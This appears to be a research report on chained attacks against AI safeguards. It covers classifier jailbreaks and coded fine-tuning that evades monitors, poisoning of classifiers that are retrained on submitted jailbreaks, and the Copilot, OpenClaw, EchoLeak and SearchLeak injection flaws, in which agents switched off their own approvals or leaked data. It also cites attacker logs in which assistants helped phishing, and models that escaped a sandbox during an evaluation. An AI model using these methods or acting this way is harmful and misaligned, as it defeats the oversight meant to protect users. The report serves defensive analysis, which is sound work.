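The two teams disagree about what an answer classifier should read. McKenzie and colleagues showed theirs only the answer, because text in the user's prompt that fools one classifier might fool any other that reads the same prompt. Cunningham and colleagues had theirs read the prompt too, because a classifier can't interpret a coded answer without it. Their red-team results favor reading both, but BPJ's success against the newer classifier suggests that McKenzie's worry was reasonable. A developer could use both kinds of classifier, though this would take more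 compute.

### When combined jailbreaks help or hinder each other

STACK's pieces worked together because a search had fitted them to the pipeline. Combining known techniques without such a search is much less effective. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple techniques, such as translating a request or placing it in a story, to 520 harmful requests. It tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek chat model.

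A pair counted as a success if both techniques were still recognizable in the final prompt and

ASR(A then B) > max(ASR(A), ASR(B))

where ASR is the attack success rate. Only 5% to 14% of pairs passed, depending on the model, and no pair passed on all three. Since any gain counted, however small, some of these successes may be chance.

Many pairs failed because one technique made the other unusable. Scrambling the characters of a request, for example, left later steps with text they couldn't use. In other cases both techniques remained intact, but the result was still worse. Fictional stories alone worked 47% to 70% of the time, far more often than any other technique in the set. Adding a story often improved a weaker technique, but the combination did worse than the story by itself. An experimenter who compared the combination only with the weaker technique would have wrongly concluded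 that the two techniques strengthened each other.

The models are old, and the procedure couldn't revise a pair after it failed. An attacker who searches for a good combination can do better, as STACK shows. Still, the experiment suggests that red teams can't assume two attacks are more dangerous together, and that they need to compare a combination with the strongest attack in it.

### Fine-tuning a model so that a classifier cannot read it

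*Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) combines two classes of attack. The attacker first uses a commercial fine-tuning service to teach a model a private code, then asks harmful questions in that code. The paper assumes that the attacker can supply training examples and reward signals but has no direct access to the model's weights, and that Constitutional Classifiers screen both the training data and every later conversation. The coded exchanges evaded the classifiers over 99% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept at least 95% of its accuracy on three sets of difficult questions, though smaller models lost far more. Haiku's answers to bug-bounty questions scored 85%, compared with 89% for a version without safety training.

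The fine-tuning doesn't change the classifier, but it teaches the model a code that the classifier can't read, which breaks the assumption that the classifier can read whatever the model can. A user could instead explain a code in the prompt, but the classifier would read the explanation too, and Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to block attempts to set up coded communication.

Probes look promising here because they read the model's internal activity instead of the text. Sel and colleagues trained probes on uncoded text. On models that had learned the code, the probes scored a coded harmful question higher than a coded harmless one 97% to 99% of the time. On models that hadn't learned it, the probes did no better than chance, since those models couldn't decode the question either. The team tried and failed to train models to evade the probes, though they cite other work in which attackers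 did hide harmful activity from similar monitors. The way a developer uses the probe also matters. In Anthropic's combined score, the classifier still has 45% of the weight when it finds nothing wrong.

### What a chain adds to an adaptive attack

All the cross-class results so far need a control. A chain's contribution is b − a, where b is the chain's success rate and a is the success rate of attacks when nobody has tampered with the defense. Researchers often measure a with a fixed set of known attacks. If an attacker who adapts to the defense can already beat it, this measurement underestimates a and makes the chain look more powerful than it is.

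Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) provide this control in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. They used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants, adapted each attack to the defense, and allowed themselves plenty of computing power. Most defenses then failed over 90% of the time.

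Nasr's team beat StruQ in every case they tested. Meta SecAlign had stopped the hidden instructions in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but the team's attacks succeeded against it 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks. Three of four separate detectors failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Combining detectors didn't solve the problem. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants together succeeded in every case.

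The comparison between these figures and the chains is rough because the experiments used different models and tasks, and the last row counts only whether text got past the classifier.

| Defense | Attacks not adapted to it | Adaptive attack of the same class | Cross-class chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 2% or less | 100% | 96% to 100% (poisoned data, then injection) |
| SecAlign | 2% or less on most tasks | 96% | About 98% on one task (poisoned data, then injection) |
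| Constitutional Classifiers | Near 0% for most jailbreaks | 92% to 100% (BPJ) | Over 99% (fine-tuning, then coded prompts) |

The chains add almost nothing to the success rate. A company that has tested StruQ only against handwritten injections should worry about adaptive attacks before backdoors.

Success rates don't measure what each attacker needs, however. Nasr's team could try an attack, see how it did and improve it. Against the detectors, their search also received the detector's confidence score. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant may get one try and no reply. Someone who submits a jailbreak to a company may also get one try, and never sees the variants that the company's model writes. A backdoor's trigger can work on the first attempt because the attacker prepared the model in advance.

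Chained attacks can also be harder to detect when they are carried out. A classifier repeatedly flags BPJ's attempts before one succeeds, while an email with a backdoor trigger is a single message that the defense never flags. Developers can respond to an adaptive attack by retraining on the prompts it produced, but this kind of training may leave a backdoor in place, as SecAlign's did.

To chain attacks, the attacker needs a second kind of access and leaves evidence elsewhere. A backdoor requires poisoned samples in the victim's training data, and the first stage of Trojan-Speak alone used about 25,000 training examples. A developer who inspects training data carefully may find the first step of a chain more easily than the last.

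The fairest comparison would give both attackers the same number of attempts and the same monitoring. For Constitutional Classifiers, that means running BPJ on ordinary accounts that Anthropic can ban. If bans stopped most searches, the value of a would fall, and an attack through fine-tuning would add much more than it does in the table. Davies and colleagues expect repeated flags to lead to bans, but their experiments don't show how often a careful attacker would finish before being banned.

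## Disclosed product flaws in which one attack switched off another's safeguard

Shipped products provide a different kind of evidence from experiments, in which researchers choose the model, the defense and the attacker's access. Security researchers who break into a product usually report the flaw privately, wait for a fix and then publish an account of the attack. Each account shows that attacks could be chained against a real system, but researchers rarely publish their failed attempts, so a handful of successes can't show how common such chains are. Several of the researchers below also work for companies that sell protection against these attacks, which gives them a reason to make a flaw sound dramatic.

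### GitHub Copilot: an agent that could turn off its own approval dialog

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside the code editor VS Code. In agent mode, it can edit files and run commands on the developer's computer. VS Code asks the developer to approve risky actions, such as running a command. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes this approval step as the main defense against injected instructions.

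VS Code also let the agent edit files in the open project without asking, including one that held VS Code's own settings. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an experimental setting, present in the ordinary version, that turned off every confirmation. Instructions planted in source code or a web page could get the agent to turn on that setting and then run a command the attacker chose. Rehberger's demonstration opened the calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware.

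GitHub explains that developers could review and undo each edit only after VS Code had saved it, and that programs watching the file could act on the edit immediately. A GitHub researcher exploited the same weakness through another setting, which controls the helper programs VS Code starts.

Rehberger reported the flaw, now listed as CVE-2025-53773, on June 29, 2025. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, replied that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix in August. At least two other researchers had found the flaw independently, so it probably wasn't very hard to find. VS Code later stopped the agent from editing files outside the project, and GitHub announced that changes to sensitive files, such as configuration files, would need confirmation. Both accounts describe demonstrations, not criminal use.

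Neither account measures how much the chain added to the injection alone. With the dialog on, an injected command would still have run whenever the developer approved it, so turning the dialog off would have made little difference for a developer who approves everything without reading.

### OpenClaw: a stolen token that opened the sandbox

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can read its owner's messages and control the owner's computer. By default, it asks before running dangerous commands. Owners can also confine commands to a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the machine. Other programs can change both protections through OpenClaw's API, the interface they use to control it.

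depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes a chain that begins when the owner visits a malicious web page. OpenClaw's control page accepted the address of a new server from a link, connected to it and sent it the owner's login token, which works like a password. Most owners run OpenClaw on their own computers, which outsiders can't reach directly. But OpenClaw accepted connections from any website open in the owner's browser, so the malicious page could use the browser as a bridge.

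The token gave the attacker administrator rights. With these, the attacker could use the API to turn off approval requests and make commands run outside the sandbox, and then run anything on the owner's computer. This required no flaw in the sandbox, because the API had a setting that bypassed it.

OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a public copy of the project's advisory, lists version 2026.1.29 as the fix. Owners must now confirm a new server address before OpenClaw connects to it. This protects the token but does not reduce what someone could do with a token stolen another way.

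Reports conflict on whether criminals have used this flaw. On February 3, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a proof of concept but no exploitation, according to GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws. VPNCentral's *Hacking Groups Target OpenClaw AI Framework in Mass Attacks* lists this flaw among those used in a wave of break-ins, but it also describes attackers using control panels that had no password, an attack that would not require a stolen token.

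OpenClaw later had flaws more like Copilot's. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026), versions before 2026.3.28 let the agent itself silently turn off command approval. A guard was supposed to stop the agent from changing the owner's protected settings, but OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) reports that it missed several, including the sandbox policy. The maintainers extended the guard in version 2026.4.20.

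The extended guard was still incomplete. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that the maintainers kept the list of protected settings by hand, and OpenClaw had gained settings that weren't on it. Version 2026.4.23 reversed the rule by letting the agent change only a few named settings, so a new setting that the maintainers forget to list is now protected.

### EchoLeak: three filters passed in turn

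Microsoft 365 Copilot is a separate product that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how an email from an outsider could make it leak that information. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft had three relevant safeguards:

- A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injections.
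- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers.
- A browser policy allowed the page to load images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's.

Ravia's team at Aim Labs got past the safeguards one at a time. The classifier missed the email's instructions because they read as though they were meant for a human. The filter didn't recognize some less common ways of writing a link. The team then had Copilot put an image in its answer, because browsers load images without a click. The browser policy blocked images from the attacker's server, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request, and the stolen data was sent out as part of that address.

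The attack worked only if the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. The team showed that questions on various topics could do this, but gave no success rate.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the discovery and private report of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, to January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on June 11. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

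Reddy and Gujral suggest marking text from outside the company and telling the model not to follow commands in it, which would again depend on the model following instructions. They also recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the model's input. A program could enforce this separation without relying on the model, though Copilot would then be less useful for questions that involve both.

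### SearchLeak: a similar gap a year later

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described another chain, in the search tool of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The search tool treated text in the link as instructions, so an attacker could tell Copilot to search the victim's mailbox and put what it found in the address of an image.

Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in Copilot's answers into harmless plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing, so the browser loaded an image while the answer was still arriving. The browser policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch an outside address. In the demonstration, this leaked the title of an email, which can contain a login code. Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses.

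Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had closed the route used in EchoLeak, but another approved service could still pass data to an outsider.

Microsoft has patched SearchLeak. According to The Next Web, the company listed it as CVE-2026-42824 on June 4 and rated it critical. However, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database on the standard ten-point scale. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence of attacks when the flaw was disclosed.

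Researchers kept finding attacks on the same product family. In August, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that a malicious document could lead to an escape from Copilot's sandbox and let an attacker keep sending prompts and reading the replies. The same month, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported an attack chain that combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory.

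In December, the team behind EchoLeak, now at Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks that needed no click, under the name ReLeak. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed all three between September 17 and November 15, and that Cato knew of no real attacks. The headline *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) is therefore misleading. That article also calls ReLeak a "campaign." *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made."

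These discoveries partly support that complaint, because fixing individual routes evidently didn't prevent similar attacks. They don't show that Copilot is less safe than its competitors, because researchers have good reason to concentrate on a widely used product that others have already broken.

### Which of these chains cross classes

The table sorts the flaws by the kinds of weakness each attack used.

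| Flaw | Weaknesses used | What happened to the safeguards | Kind of chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Prompt injection, then settings the agent could edit | The agent turned off approvals | Cross-class |
| OpenClaw, stolen token | Ordinary software flaws | The attacker turned off approvals and left the sandbox | Same-class |
| OpenClaw, later flaws | Prompt injection, then settings the agent could edit | The agent could turn off approvals or change the sandbox policy | Cross-class |
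| EchoLeak | Prompt injection, then gaps in web filters | The attack got past all three | Cross-class, but nothing disabled |
| SearchLeak | Instructions in a link, then gaps in web filters | The attack got past both | Cross-class, but nothing disabled |

OpenClaw's token flaw is hard to classify because every step exploited ordinary software, but the approvals and sandboxes it disabled exist largely to limit the damage from a misbehaving agent. An attack of one class therefore removed defenses built against another, even though the attacker didn't then use prompt injection. EchoLeak and SearchLeak fit the strict definition of a chain less well because they evaded the filters without damaging them.

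Copilot and EchoLeak would be same-class chains in the table if only the places where the attacker has to plant something counted, since one piece of text was enough for each. They therefore take less effort than attacks that also require poisoned training data. The second weakness was already in the products' software.

### Controls within reach and filters that rely on each other

Copilot and OpenClaw stored their controls where the agent or its interface could change them. Embrace The Red calls this a fairly common design flaw in agents. When developers run several agents on one project, one agent may also be able to rewrite another's settings. Testing the approval dialog alone would not reveal either problem.

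EchoLeak and SearchLeak exploited filters that each covered part of the problem and relied on another filter for the rest. Microsoft's link filter recognized the usual link formats, so the browser policy had to stop the others. The policy approved entire domains, which is safe only if no service on those domains will forward data elsewhere. In SearchLeak, the conversion to plain text protected only the finished answer, so the browser policy was the only protection while Copilot was still writing.

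These filters failed for different reasons, so correlated failure was not the problem. The researchers could see how far each attempt got and then work on the next obstacle, as in STACK. Varonis recommends cleaning an answer when the browser displays it, and checking approved domains for services that fetch outside addresses.

### Enforcing limits outside the agent's reach

A more general solution is to enforce limits somewhere the agent can't change them. GitHub recommends running Copilot in a container or on a separate virtual machine. That helps only if the agent can't choose to run commands elsewhere, as it could under OpenClaw's settings.

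*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a defense that works in the kernel, the core of an operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or connect to a network, whatever instructions prompted it. An administrator installs Argus under a separate account, so the agent can't edit its settings or shut it down.

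Argus derives the agent's permissions from what the user typed. If the user asks for a summary of a report, the agent may read the report but not delete it. Text in a web page or email can't add permissions. The system then handles each operation as follows:

1. The agent can freely read most files and edit those in its working folder. Argus pauses any attempt to send data, change files elsewhere, delete files that existed before the session, or interfere with other programs.
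2. Argus checks whether the user's request or the administrator's policy permits the paused operation.
3. If neither does, a separate language model judges whether the task requires the operation. It must approve with a confidence of at least 0.7.
4. Without approval, Argus stops the process that attempted the operation and lets the agent try another way. After ten such interventions, it ends the session.

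Argus also tracks sensitive data. After a process reads a password file, Argus treats that process and any program it starts as carrying the secret. They can then send data only to destinations named in the user's request, unless the language model approves another.

The team tested Argus with four models that ran real commands on a Linux machine. They ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if any run succeeded. The table covers 111 attacks and 43 harmless tasks.

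| Model | Attack success without Argus | With Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The attack figures exclude 15 attempts to shut Argus down, because the published totals without Argus also exclude them. The 38.9% that Kashyap and colleagues report for GPT-5.1 with Argus includes those 15 attempts.

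Argus worked best against attacks that looked different from normal work. On GPT-5.1, it cut the success rate of attacks that ran the attacker's commands from 100% to 0%. Attacks hidden in search results still succeeded 80% of the time, because leaking data through a search looks much like an ordinary search. Argus still relies on a language model to judge such cases, although not the one under attack.

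None of the attempts to shut Argus down succeeded on any of the four models, which supports keeping controls out of the agent's reach. But an attacker can also leave the monitor running and look for actions it permits. Six attacks probed Argus's rules directly, and three of them succeeded on every model except Opus 4.7. Argus did not reduce the success rate of these attacks on the other three models. Six attacks is a small sample, but other defenses have done so badly against adaptive attacks that this result deserves more weight than the averages.

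Kashyap and colleagues also compared defenses on GPT-5.1, this time including the shutdown attempts. Two prompt-based defenses stopped fewer than 4% of attacks. CaMeL, which restricts an agent's planned actions before it carries them out, stopped 54.8%, and Argus stopped 61.1%. They differed more in usefulness, with the agent completing 98% of its tasks under Argus and 77% under CaMeL. The same team designed both Argus and the test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

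The paper cites the GitHub Copilot flaw as an example of an attack that Argus can limit. Argus's rules would probably let the agent change the settings file, because the file is in the project, and would let the calculator open. If the injected command tried to upload the developer's files, Argus would intervene even with the approval dialog off, because its limit is in the kernel.

Argus would help much less with the other three flaws. Its threat model excludes weaknesses in the agent's own software, such as the one that exposed OpenClaw's token. EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent data out through a browser and Microsoft's servers, but Argus monitors a single agent's processes on a Linux machine. Like the monitors Aljumaily and colleagues simulated, Argus can't prevent harm done through permitted actions.

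The threat model also excludes models corrupted during training. But most of Argus's checks don't depend on why an agent misbehaves, so they might still limit a backdoored agent, though Kashyap and colleagues didn't test this.

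## What the records of real attackers show

Researchers built or discovered nearly all the chains described so far, and there is little sign that criminals used the product flaws among them. Records of actual attacks better show what attackers choose to do. In the most detailed of these records, attackers mostly got what they wanted from AI models by asking for it and claiming to have permission.

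### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave a log of what people type into them. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, analyzes such logs from attackers' machines. The attackers had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

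Cisco Talos doesn't give the total number of logs or attackers. Its analysts describe about eleven cases, and the amount of material varies a lot between them. They had five sessions from a man running a bulk-mail operation and 64 from a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who tested websites for weaknesses. A Chinese-speaking operator left only two sessions, but the assistant took more than 4,200 actions in them.

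Many attackers claimed to own the system they were attacking, or said the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug-bounty program. The records show no elaborate encoding or other sophisticated tricks. The bulk-mail operator's assistant at first called his messages "phishing-adjacent". When he claimed that the recipients were former users of his own service, the assistant withdrew its objection and made up another excuse for him.

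Other attackers split a harmful project across several sessions and files so no single request looked dangerous. Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks, automated this approach. It divided the work among more than a dozen specialized agents with 15 written playbooks, without giving any agent the whole objective. Its operators broke into several organizations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and the analysts found almost no sign that a model had objected.

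Cisco Talos concludes that guardrails offered little protection, but the individual cases are more mixed. One assistant refused to run an attack against a live website without written authorization and refused to build a form for stealing passwords. Others required proof of permission. There is no count of requests and refusals, so we can't calculate an attack success rate. In two cases, we can't tell from the logs how the attacker got the model's help, because one had no surviving conversation and the other's conversations didn't mention the attack tools.

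Nearly all of these methods are jailbreaks, and most involve only one step. A Russian-speaking fraud operator came closest to a chain by saving a note in the assistant's memory that all targets were approved in advance and that the assistant should not refuse. The operator intended the note to weaken the model's refusals in every later session. Since the attacker was the user throughout, this is a same-class chain.

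### Injection that prepared a later attack

AI developers have a different sample because they can observe misuse of their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one that combined attack classes.

A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, planted instructions in the sandbox that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. The sandbox exposed the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys to several companies' models. The attacker used those keys to run further attacks on the vendor and on unrelated targets. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques. Its aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to do so failed.

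Here prompt injection clearly prepared later attacks, but they probably did not depend on it, because GTG-50020 had been using other keys and switched once the stolen ones were available. The stolen keys provided free computing. They also provided cover, because a provider attributes the activity to the key's rightful owner. This cover could help with an attack such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needs hundreds of thousands of queries, because account bans might otherwise stop it. That would be a cross-class chain in the strict sense, but GTG-50020 is not known to have tried it.

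Anthropic also saw several attackers use prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to different AI models. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so the requests blended in with the owners' traffic.

Microsoft observed many real attempts at another kind of preparation, which it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. An attacker creates a link that opens an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt containing instructions to remember a recommendation. Despite the name, this doesn't involve training data. The planted memory can bias answers long after the victim clicks the link, though it doesn't have to disable a safeguard to do so.

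### Other routes in the threat reports

As of February 2026, Google (2026) had seen frequent attempts by private companies to copy a model's abilities by querying it, but no direct attacks by state-backed groups on frontier models or generative AI products. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers still had no breakthrough method of getting past the core security of frontier models. Some told the model to act as a security expert in a made-up scenario, a trick about as simple as those in the Cisco logs.

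Others attacked the software around the models. They published malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, and in March a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several widely used programs, including LiteLLM. The tampered code stole passwords and keys, and the group made money from them by working with extortion gangs. Some of these attacks had many steps, but every step exploited ordinary software.

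Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report (2026) lists AI systems as a target that attackers already exploit to run commands and steal data. It also says that attackers still rely heavily on deceiving people to get into organizations.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers scams and covert influence operations. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that attackers usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use more than one model. These are combinations of tools, and most of the victims were people rather than AI systems, so the cases provide little evidence about chains either way.

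| Recorded activity | First step | What it made possible | Kind of combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud operator's saved note (Cisco Talos) | Claim of permission in memory | Fewer refusals in later sessions | Same-class chain |
| Attack on an evaluation sandbox (Anthropic) | Prompt injection | Further attacks using stolen keys | Cross-class, but the later attacks probably didn't need it |
| Planted recommendations (Microsoft) | Prompt in a link | Biased answers later | Preparation, with no known loss of a safeguard |
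| Tampering with LiteLLM (Google) | Altered software | Theft of keys, then extortion | Ordinary software only |

None of these incidents involved poisoned training data, and no attacker in them clearly used one class of attack to disable an AI safeguard against another.

### How many chains the records could miss

An absence of chains in the records would mean more if investigators were equally likely to notice every kind of attack. Let s be the true share of attacks that are cross-class chains, d_c the probability that a chain ends up in the records, and d_s the same probability for a simpler attack. The share of chains in the records is then

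s·d_c / (s·d_c + (1 − s)·d_s)

As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of attacks are chains, and investigators record 1% of chains and 20% of simpler attacks. Chains would then make up 0.26% of the records, and a collection of 100 recorded attacks would contain no chains about 77% of the time.

There are good reasons to think d_c is low. The Cisco logs come from people who left their files exposed, and attackers who plan a chain over several months may be more careful. Anthropic has analyzed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse, but it found them through its own automated safeguards and investigations, so an attacker who had disabled or avoided those safeguards would be less likely to appear in the sample.

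Prompt logs are also a poor place to look for data poisoning, because an attacker can publish a poisoned dataset without asking a coding assistant for help. If the backdoor works, the trigger appears in the victim's records, where it may look like an ordinary email. The attackers in the Cisco logs mostly used AI to attack websites and other computers. The main AI defense in their way was the assistant's refusals, so they had no reason to defeat training against prompt injection.

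Some selection effects, however, make cross-class chains more likely to appear in these records. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or novel, and a successful chain would have been an obvious choice. Cisco's sample includes highly skilled attackers, so a lack of ability doesn't explain all the simple methods. Both points make it less likely that chains against AI safeguards are already common, but they are weak evidence about attacks that nobody detected.

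### Why attackers might not bother

Even a perfect record of past attacks would show only what attackers did against past defenses. An attack that costs c per attempt and succeeds with probability p costs c/p per success on average. Suppose a false claim of permission costs $1 of effort and works half the time, while a chain costs $1,000 and works 98% of the time. The claim costs $2 per success and the chain about $1,020, so a sensible attacker would make the claim. If better refusal training cut the claim's success rate to one in 10,000, the claim would cost $10,000 per success and the chain would be cheaper.

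Attackers can also choose an easier target. A Spanish-speaking attacker in the Cisco logs spent a long time arguing with a model that refused to help, then switched to one with no safeguards. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger protections than the models the attackers used. The protections may have stopped these attackers or sent them elsewhere, but some may have gone undetected.

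Someone who wants help writing malicious code can switch to another model, because many models can write it. But someone who wants a particular company's mail has to get past whatever defenses that company's assistant has, so chaining attacks is more likely to be worth the trouble. If the records are mostly of attackers who want general help, risk estimates based on them will be too low for a system that holds something unique.

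There is still a strong case for concentrating on simple attacks, because developers have limited time and these attacks already cause a lot of damage. Anthropic reports that most intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, began with compromised credentials. After breaking into one software provider, the suspected affiliates took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The email company should therefore protect its keys and its staff's logins before it searches for a backdoor that may not exist. The records are better evidence for that order of priorities than for ignoring chains, and they don't settle which attackers a safety argument should cover.

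### Agents that write and run attacks

The cost comparison could change quickly if AI agents do the work. Building a chain takes many failed attempts and knowledge of several kinds of system, and until recently an attacker needed skilled people for both. There is now good evidence that agents can take over much of this labor in ordinary hacking.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google in which a criminal used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run the theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours. The latest edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in November that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous systems of several agents.

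Agents can also adapt an attack to a defense. In Anthropic's report, a Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malicious software. When one did, the agents changed the software and tested it again until none of the products detected it. The same kind of search made STACK and Boundary Point Jailbreaking effective against AI classifiers, though the group used it against ordinary security software.

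The clearest evidence that AI can find whole attack chains comes from a test, not a criminal attack. Cisco Talos cites disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face about models that escaped their sandbox during an evaluation, found and combined real software flaws, and broke into production systems. The evaluators had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards. The incident shows that models can link attack steps, but the flaws were in ordinary software. It doesn't show that models can use poisoned data or a jailbreak to disable another safeguard.

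Agents also fail often. In the Cisco logs, one assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords without logging in, and another repeatedly attacked a server but never gained control of it. The bulk-mail operator's assistant spent much of its time repairing problems it had caused. Failures that use few resources matter less to an attacker who can keep trying, as long as each attempt gives some feedback and doesn't alert the victim.

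This is why agents will probably help attackers much more with some chains than with others. An agent could write the 18 submissions in Huang and colleagues' attack very quickly, but it would still have to wait for the developer to retrain the classifier, and it might never learn whether the poison had worked. A program that anyone can install, such as OpenClaw, is easier to practice on. A Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report already had agents test and revise attacks against its own copies of security products until the attacks worked. An attacker could do the same with an AI assistant and its approval settings, and the victim would see nothing until the attacker used the finished chain.

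## Whether safety cases should assume chained attacks

Before releasing a model with dangerous knowledge, a developer has to decide which attackers its safety argument covers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. It numbers its claims and lists the evidence for each, so readers can check which claims a chained attack would weaken.

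### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

The top claim, C0, is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a chosen threshold T. It depends on three others:

- **C1:** The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one known path to harm.
- **C2:** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, this help will not push the risk above T.
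- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place.

A novice here is a lone person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer trains the assistant to refuse, checks users' identities, runs classifiers on prompts and answers, and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its models every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has collected.

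To test these safeguards, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long the tester spends evading the safeguards. It then combines the results into a curve, E(r), of the time a person needs to evade the safeguards on r requests.

The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their scores. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks to work out how much time to add. Daily retraining runs during the main test, though an appendix describes how to test it separately too. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute,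 explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical.

An "uplift model" then turns the curve into risk. For any version of the assistant, the expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards change only p. If a novice with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, then

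p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but E(r) days later. Uplift, the assistant's contribution to risk, is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

In an invented example, novices make 50 attempts a year, and an unprotected assistant gives a 10% chance of success to anyone who works for 60 days and makes 120 requests. If 40% of attempts last that long, the expected number of successes is two a year. If evading the safeguards takes another 90 days and only 5% of attempts last the full 150 days, that number falls to 0.25. If 0.1 would have succeeded without any assistant, the uplift is 0.15 successes a year, multiplied by D.

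The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to fix any problem within a month of seeing the risk head above the threshold T. To check that a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because each novice still needed a long time to do the work.

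### Walking a poisoned submission through the claims

An attacker can exploit the daily retraining. Huang and colleagues showed that submitted jailbreaks can corrupt a classifier through the language model that writes variants of them. The example case doesn't mention such a model, but the developer could use one, as Anthropic does.

A skilled attacker submits poisoned jailbreaks, and the classifier retrained on them learns to pass most harmful requests that mention a certain concept. The attacker then tells a novice which concept to mention.

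| Claim in the case | Main support for it | After the poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| The developer will fix problems within a month of identifying them (C2.1) | The developer's written procedures | Still true, but the developer may not identify the problem |
| The tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the live ones (C2.2.1.3) | Retraining happens more often in the test, and nothing else differs | Fails if the live classifier has absorbed poison that the tested one hadn't |
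| Red-team members are more capable than novices and at least as well resourced (C2.2.1.4) | Hiring, pay and access | Fails for a novice who knows the concept, unless the red team learns it too |
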